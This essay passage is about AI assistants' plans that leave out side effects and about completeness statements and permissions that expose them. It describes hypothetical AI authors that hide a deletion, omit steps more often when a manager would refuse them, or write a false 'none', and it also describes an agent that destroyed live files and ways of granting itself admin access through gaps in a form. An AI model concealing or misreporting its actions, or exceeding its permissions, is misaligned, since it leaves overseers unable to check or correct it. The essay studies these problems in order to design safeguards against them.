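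That puts the assistant closer to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In one experiment in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), 155 people imagined selling land that would be worth more with commercial buildings on it. They asked the buyer about plans for residential use, and later learned that the buyer had known the land would soon qualify for commercial development. They rated how unethical the buyer's answer was, from 1 to 7.

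| The buyer's answer | How unethical |
|---|---|
| Honest: the buyer intends commercial use | 3.24 |
| Paltering: the buyer has only ever built homes before | 4.30 |
| False: the buyer intends residential use | 4.61 |

The gap between paltering (misleading someone with true statements) and lying could easily be chance. In another experiment, with 258 people, palterers rated themselves as more ethical than the people they misled did. Some participants played a seller whose car had twice failed to start, and who told a buyer only that it drove well and had started in freezing weather. They rated their own ethics 3.42 out of 7, while people playing the buyer gave the seller 2.49. In a further study, sellers rated themselves lower when the buyer had asked directly about the engine (2.74) than when the buyer hadn't (3.41). A manager who requests a plan has, in effect, asked what the assistant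 will do, so an assistant that thinks its plan is acceptable because all four lines are true should expect the manager to judge it less favorably.

One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, later came under investigation over data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the data for the paltering studies, three of her four co-authors say she was involved only in a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the figures here come from that survey.

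Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021) reports research at Kobe University in which both groups judged such lies more leniently than spoken ones. Peter DeScioli and colleagues, whose work is described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them*, suspected that people choose omissions partly because of how they expect others to judge them. If so, reviewers who forgive an unlisted deletion more readily than a false line give authors a reason to leave deletions out, which is an argument against basing the rules for plans on these intuitions.

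### Why no author owes a full list

Every plan leaves out infinitely many facts. The assistant doesn't mention, for example, that the servers will use electricity. Leaving out a true fact can't alone make an author responsible for what the reviewer failed to learn, or every author would be at fault.

The usual reply is that authors have to disclose only the effects that bear on the decision to approve, that they know about or could easily find out about, and that the reviewer could not easily discover. American medical law uses a similar limit. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a young man that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant, but not those that everyone knows about.

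This reply answers the objection about the servers' electricity, but each of its conditions needs care. An effect can matter to this manager's decision for reasons no author could guess, such as a superstition about Fridays. The fair standard is what would matter to a reasonable reviewer, plus anything this manager has told the assistant.

Whether a fact is cheap to find out depends on what is at stake. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of a loss multiplied by its size L:

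$$B<P\times L$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that step 3 takes the application offline, and that moving the work to Sunday would save the company $3,000 if it does. Checking the settings is then worth up to $600, and takes the assistant seconds. By the same reasoning, the agent that deleted thousands of live files through the junctions in an old mirror should have listed the mirror's contents first. The check would have taken almost no effort, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the project would have justified it. Because AI systems can read files quickly, they have to check more than a person would.

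The condition about what the reviewer could discover is the easiest to abuse. The manager could have discovered the deletion by asking, "Will you delete the old table?" If that counts as easy to discover, the duty covers almost nothing and the reviewer bears the risk. The condition should cover only what the reviewer could work out from the plan and their own knowledge. That includes the logins but not the deletion.

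Small risks can also add up. If a plan omits fifty independent effects because each has only a 1% chance of happening, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will happen. The author can cover them in one line, for example by writing that several minor services may restart.

### Four authors and four unlisted steps

The table shows the tests under which the author is responsible for each omission. It is based on the assumptions that the manager asked for every important step and that the first three authors understood the request as the manager did. The table leaves out the view that readers infer at their own risk because, on that view, no author is fully responsible for any of the sixteen omissions.

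| Unlisted step | Conceals the step | Is careless | Could not have known | Follows a convention the manager doesn't share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Logins | None | None | None | None |
| (b) Ten minutes offline | Intention, foresight, convention | Foresight and convention, if the settings show the restart | None | Foresight, if the author knew that downtime mattered here |
| (c) Outside checking service | Intention, foresight, convention | Foresight, convention | None | Foresight, because privacy rules differ between companies |
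| (d) Deletion | Intention, foresight, convention | Foresight, convention | None | Foresight, because companies differ in how long they keep old tables |

Nobody is responsible for omitting the logins, because the manager expects them and forms no false belief. An author could be unaware even of steps (c) and (d) if it used a respected copying tool with an undocumented fault that sent out the sample and deleted the table. It should still tell the manager as soon as it finds out.

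The hardest case is the assistant that learned its trade from teams that always delete old tables. It hid nothing, but it understood the request differently from the manager. The manager could also have foreseen that other people delete old tables, so both share responsibility for the misunderstanding. The assistant bears more of it, because it only needed to add one line to the plan, whereas the manager would have had to ask about every habit the two might not share.

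### When the author is an AI system

The intention test seems hard to apply to AI systems, because people disagree about whether they have intentions and how to tell. A manager can instead ask whether a model omits a step more often when the manager is likely to refuse it. Suppose someone gives a model the same migration several hundred times and, in half of the runs, tells it that the manager usually refuses deletions. Suppose also that, among the runs in which the model deletes the table, it listed the deletion in 95% of plans for easygoing managers and 60% of plans for strict ones. Its omissions would then depend on the chance of refusal, as a concealing person's would. A skeptic could still call this a habit left over from training, but the manager would need the same precautions either way.

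We can judge foresight and convention without settling what the model wants, by asking what a competent author with the same information would have predicted and whether the manager had set a rule about deletions. An AI system that has learned from the records of thousands of companies is particularly likely to follow a convention that this manager doesn't share.

When an AI author omits something it should have listed, responsibility for putting things right has to fall on people and organizations, because the system can't pay for the lost records. Guido Calabresi, a scholar of accident law, argued in 1970 that losses should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. If 10,000 managers each spend ten minutes a week asking about deletions, that takes nearly 1,700 hours a week, whereas the model's developer may be able to correct the habit once for everyone.

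Developers can also owe disclosure. If a developer's tests show that its model often leaves deletions out of plans, that information is relevant to a customer's decision to rely on those plans, and the customer could not easily discover it. A developer that withholds it is in the same position as the assistant that hid the deletion.

The developer can't know how long this company keeps old tables. Knowing that is the job of the operator, the organization that sets up the system and gives it instructions and access. The operator allowed the assistant to delete tables and connected it to the outside checking service. It could have told the assistant to list every deletion and every transfer of customer data. An operator that required neither seems more responsible for steps (c) and (d) than a manager who approved four sensible lines.

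Reviewers are responsible for what a plan plainly shows and for asking the questions a competent person in their job would ask. A manager who approves "clean up afterwards" without asking what it covers shares the blame for the deletion. But a developer or operator might point to the manager's approval whenever something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A manager is in that position if they have no training in databases and only two minutes to review a plan that doesn't mention the old table.

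## Plan formats that say what is complete

An operator can tell its assistant to list every deletion. A manager who knows this rule can then take a plan that lists no deletions as a promise that nothing will be deleted. Computer scientists had to spell out such agreements as soon as they tried to make programs plan, because programs lack the common sense to fill gaps.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove by logic that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. Their rules established that a person who looks up a number then knows it, but the proof failed because no rule guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after using the phone book, or that the friend was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both as premises, and they saw that n actions and m changeable facts might need m × n such premises. McCarthy's *The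 Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as that of avoiding having to state everything an action doesn't change. For a company with 500 tables, accounts and running services, a four-step migration could need 2,000 lines listing what each step leaves unchanged.

### Everything unlisted stays as it was

In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe a planning program for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. By convention, the program assumes that all facts not on the add or delete lists stay as they were. When the robot goes from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a", adds "the robot is at b", and leaves the boxes where they were.

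In this style, part of the migration looks like this:

| Action | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer table | None | The new database holds the customer records |
| Point the application at the new database | The application reads the old database | The application reads the new database |
| Delete the old table | The old database holds the customer records | None |

Without the third row, the program would conclude that the old database still holds the records, and might plan a later step that depends on restoring them. The manager made the same mistake, but in STRIPS the inference is an official rule, so whoever left out the row is clearly at fault.

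The rule applies to the program's model of the world, which can be wrong. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the description of an action, used in planning, from the routine that moves the robot. An accurate-looking description of "delete the old mirror" would not have stopped the script from following junctions into the live project.

They also admit that an author may not be able to list every fact that an action makes false. If the program has worked out that two boxes are next to each other, moving one of them makes that false, but the delete list for "push" mentions only the box's position. Their solution was to record which basic facts each derived fact depends on, so that the program can check whether those facts still hold. "Customers can place orders" depends in the same way on "the application is running". But recording that dependency would reveal the ten minutes offline only if the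 author of step 3 knew that the step stops the application.

### Silence as "no" and silence as "unknown"

The same question arises with databases, which list facts instead of actions. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's records. If they contain no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption, under which anything that doesn't follow from the records is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown.

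Suppose the records cover four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If you ask who doesn't teach B, a closed-world program answers c and d. An open-world program can't name anyone, because nothing in the records rules out c or d. To answer such questions, it would also need records of the eight pairs in which the teacher doesn't teach the student.

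The closed reading saves a lot of typing, but Reiter points out that it assumes total knowledge of the subject, which is the competence assumption applied to a whole database. It can also produce contradictions. If a database records only that P is true of a or of b, the program can't derive either one, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the record. The line "archive or remove the old logs" would cause the same problem. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose rules never conclude "this or that".

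Neither reading suits the four-line plan. The closed reading implies that the assistant won't log in. With the open reading, the manager learns nothing about the old table, and the assistant could never list everything it won't do.

### Complete in some places

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a software robot that worked by typing commands on UNIX computers. The robot couldn't know everything about a large file system, but some commands gave it complete information. For example, "ls -a" lists all the files in a directory, so a file missing from the output isn't in the directory.

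The planner therefore kept one set of records for facts recorded as true or false and another for the topics on which those facts were complete. Golden and colleagues call the second set local closed-world information. To answer a question, the planner looked for the fact in the first set. If the fact was missing, the planner answered "false" when the second set included the topic and "unknown" when it did not.

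A planner can have complete information on one topic but not another. It may know the name of every file in a directory but none of their lengths. Its own actions can also make its information incomplete. If it compresses a file, that file's length becomes unknown, so it no longer knows all the lengths. Moving in a new file can have the same effect. Moving a file out leaves its information complete, because it still knows the lengths of the remaining files. This assumes that nobody else changes the files without the planner noticing, so the robot also gave its beliefs expiry dates.

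These records took work to maintain, but they stopped the robot from searching again for things it could already rule out. Etzioni et al. (1997), in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, report that reasoning with such records cut the number of actions the robot carried out by a factor of a hundred.

### A plan that a program computes

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and other computing infrastructure. Its users write a configuration describing what should exist, and the program works out the steps. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the objects it has on record, compares the configuration with that state, and proposes the changes that would make them match. The user sees each change and a summary such as "15 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", and has to type "yes" before Terraform makes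 them.

That zero is more reliable than a missing line in the assistant's plan, because Terraform computes it and prints it whether or not anyone thought about destruction. Terraform also marks some gaps by printing "known after apply" where it can't yet work out a value, such as the address of a service that doesn't exist yet.

The computed plan is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Users can skip the check of the current state to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Somebody else may also change the system between planning and execution, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it, and lets them save a plan to a file and execute that file.

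A bigger gap comes from provisioners, which run commands or scripts on the user's machine or on a new server. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* tells users to try every alternative first, because Terraform can't predictably model what provisioners do. Older HashiCorp documentation explains that this is because they "can in principle take any action."

Suppose the company's configuration creates the new database server, and a provisioner then runs a script that copies the customer table and deletes the original. Terraform would report one object to add and none to destroy. That count would be correct, because it covers only objects that Terraform manages, and the original table is data inside one of those objects. A manager who took it to mean that no data would be deleted would be wrong.

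Terraform 1.14 added "actions" for side effects that don't fit the usual pattern of creating, updating and deleting objects. HashiCorp's *Invoke actions with Terraform* gives the examples of restarting a server, changing a database password and triggering a function. The summary line now has a fourth count, as in "Actions: 1 to invoke". A user can see that the function will run and what input it will get, but not what it will do. The three original counts didn't cover such effects, although Terraform users were surely already restarting servers.

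### Ingredient lists that declare their gaps

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program. When someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a component, companies search their SBOMs for it. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* explains that a company should be able to conclude it isn't affected if the component isn't listed, a conclusion that is sound only if the list is comprehensive.

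US government guidance from 2021 accepted that many lists of software components were incomplete, and asked authors to report "known unknowns", such as components they hadn't traced. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in more than a dozen countries replaced it with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new version, as FOSSA quotes it, asks for every component, including the components of components, with "no minimum depth". Instead of reporting known unknowns, authors must now identify unknown information explicitly, and ExecutiveGov reports that they must distinguish data they lack from data they are withholding. This distinction is very useful to reviewers because more research can fill only the first kind of gap.

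CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format, lets an author declare part of the list complete, incomplete or unknown, with variants for lists that cover only the producer's own components or only other people's. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a site for software written in Perl, "unknown" usually means that the author made an effort but can't tell whether the result is complete. A separate value, "not specified", is for authors who haven't addressed completeness.

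These declarations also cover one topic at a time, like the planner's record of file names and lengths. CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Compositions* describes a separate completeness status for known flaws, so a list can be marked complete for components while its completeness for their flaws is marked unknown.

The author can still declare an incomplete list complete. CISA's new elements include a digital signature attributable to the SBOM's author, which helps establish who made a false declaration.

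### The database plan, rewritten

The assistant's plan can borrow these ideas. Suppose the company requires a completeness statement for four kinds of effect: deletions, outside connections, interruptions and costs. "None" means that the work will have no effect of that kind. "All listed" means that it will have no others besides those in the plan. "Not known" means that the assistant can't rule out more. An honest assistant might now write:

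1. Copy the customer table to the new database.
2. Check the copy by sending 500 sample records to an outside checking service.
3. Point the application at the new database.
4. Delete the old table.
5. Report when done.

| Kind of effect | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | All listed | The old customer table, in step 4 |
| Outside connections | All listed | The checking service, in step 2 |
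| Interruptions | Not known | The assistant hasn't checked whether step 3 restarts the application |
| Costs | None | The checking service is free |

The manager can now draw these conclusions about the four steps that the original plan left out:

| Step | From the original plan | From the rewritten plan |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Logins | The assistant will log in | The same, still from background knowledge |
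| (b) Ten minutes offline | Probably no interruption | Possibly an interruption, and someone should check |
| (c) Outside checking service | The records stay in the company | 500 records leave it, and nothing else connects to the outside |
| (d) Deletion | The old table stays | The assistant deletes it, and deletes nothing else |

The manager can refuse step 4, ask for a check on the company's own machines, and have the assistant read the application's settings before anyone approves step 3. The statements "nothing else connects" and "deletes nothing else" also rule out effects that neither party has mentioned, such as clearing out old backups. The original plan only implied that such effects would not happen.

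Completeness statements can go out of date, as the planner's knowledge of file lengths did. If the new database rejects some records and the assistant decides to delete them, "all listed" is no longer true, and the assistant has to stop and send a new statement.

### When "none" is false

An assistant can hide the deletion by writing "Deletions: none", but that is a false statement under both Grice's theory and the grammatical one. The manager can quote it, and the assistant can no longer use the excuse "I never said that was all". People also judge a false answer more harshly than silence, as they did in the paint-shop experiment.

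The more concealing authors would lie outright, the less a direct question protects the manager. In the earlier calculation, the manager thought a deletion 10% likely, open authors forgot to list a coming deletion 5% of the time, and concealing authors left it out 95% of the time. Suppose a direct question cuts the open authors' mistakes to 1%, and 70% of concealing authors answer it falsely. Both figures are guesses.

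| Chance that the author is concealing | Chance of deletion after silence | Chance of deletion after "none" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

If these guesses are right, the form helps most with honest authors who forget steps, and only a little with dishonest ones. If every author who hides steps were willing to lie on the form, it would not reduce the risk from dishonest authors at all.

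For some kinds of effect, software can enforce the plan, so readers don't have to rely on the assistant's honesty. If the plan lists one table to delete, the company can give the assistant permission to delete only that table. If the plan lists one outside connection, the network can block the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, makes a similar recommendation that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. The script that damaged the live project would have failed if it had been able to delete files only inside the mirror and the system had checked where each junction led. Permissions work less well for interruptions, because restarting the application may be an unavoidable part of a permitted step.

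### Kinds of effect that the form leaves out

A manager who reads completeness statements about four kinds of action is likely to assume that no other kinds matter, just as readers assume that a list of steps is complete. The form above has no entry for access, so an assistant could create an administrator account for itself without making a false statement. It also has no entry for changes to existing records, so the assistant could write "Deletions: none" and then overwrite every badly formatted date.

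STRIPS doesn't have this problem, because its designers decide in advance which facts exist, so "everything else stays the same" refers to a fixed set. Nobody has such a list for a working company, so the honest answer to a fifth entry, "Other effects", would usually be "not known".

A better source for the kinds of action is probably the list of what the assistant's accounts allow it to do, such as reading, writing, deleting, creating users, spending money and opening connections. That list is finite, and the company's administrators can print it. It still leaves out indirect effects, and somebody has to update it whenever the assistant gains a new tool.

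Defining kinds of action by their consequences also closes some loopholes. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. If nobody had kept a copy, an entry for "anything that we can't undo" would cover overwriting the dates as well as deleting the table.

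### "Not known" and the unread form

Authors can protect themselves by marking all four lines "not known", which leaves the manager knowing no more than a blanket disclaimer would. A company can prevent this by accepting "not known" only where the author might really not know. The assistant chooses whether to delete the table and whether to use an outside service, so on those two lines it should answer "none" or "all listed", or ask the manager to decide. It may not know about interruptions, but it should then say what it has checked and what it would take to find out. A manager should also be suspicious of "not known" when the author could have found the answer in a few seconds.

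A form can also fail because nobody reads it. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time, and fatigue. A tired manager who has seen "Deletions: none" two hundred times may not notice that today the line reads "all listed". One remedy, suggested by Terraform's one-line summary, is to put the entries that need attention at the top and combine the "none" entries into a single line.

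Another option is to have someone check the actions as well as the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users first edited an agent's step-by-step plan, then approved or changed each action as the agent reached it. This would give the manager a second chance to notice the deletion just before it happened, but it would also interrupt them at every action.

A model can do some of this checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), researchers wrote 18 actions for an assistant to attempt during a simulated day, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. A model judged each action from the user's task, the current request and a neutral description of the action. It let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far and three that didn't need referring. This is encouraging, but the test used a small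 set of scripted actions, and the model had neutral descriptions of them, which a reviewer with only the assistant's own account of step 2 would not have.

In the same study, some participants set four standing rules before the assistant acted. The rules sorted actions by kind of consequence and determined whether each one ran, stopped or needed approval. They resemble the completeness form, but here the manager states in advance which kinds of effect are acceptable, so what the plan's author leaves out matters much less.

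Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers notice a false "none", or how long a form can get before they stop reading it. Some studies of plan review couldn't have shown this. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants accepted or rejected plans for moving balls between rooms, a standard puzzle in which each action changes only what its definition names. Those plans could be wrong, but they couldn't have unstated side effects, such as deleting a database table.
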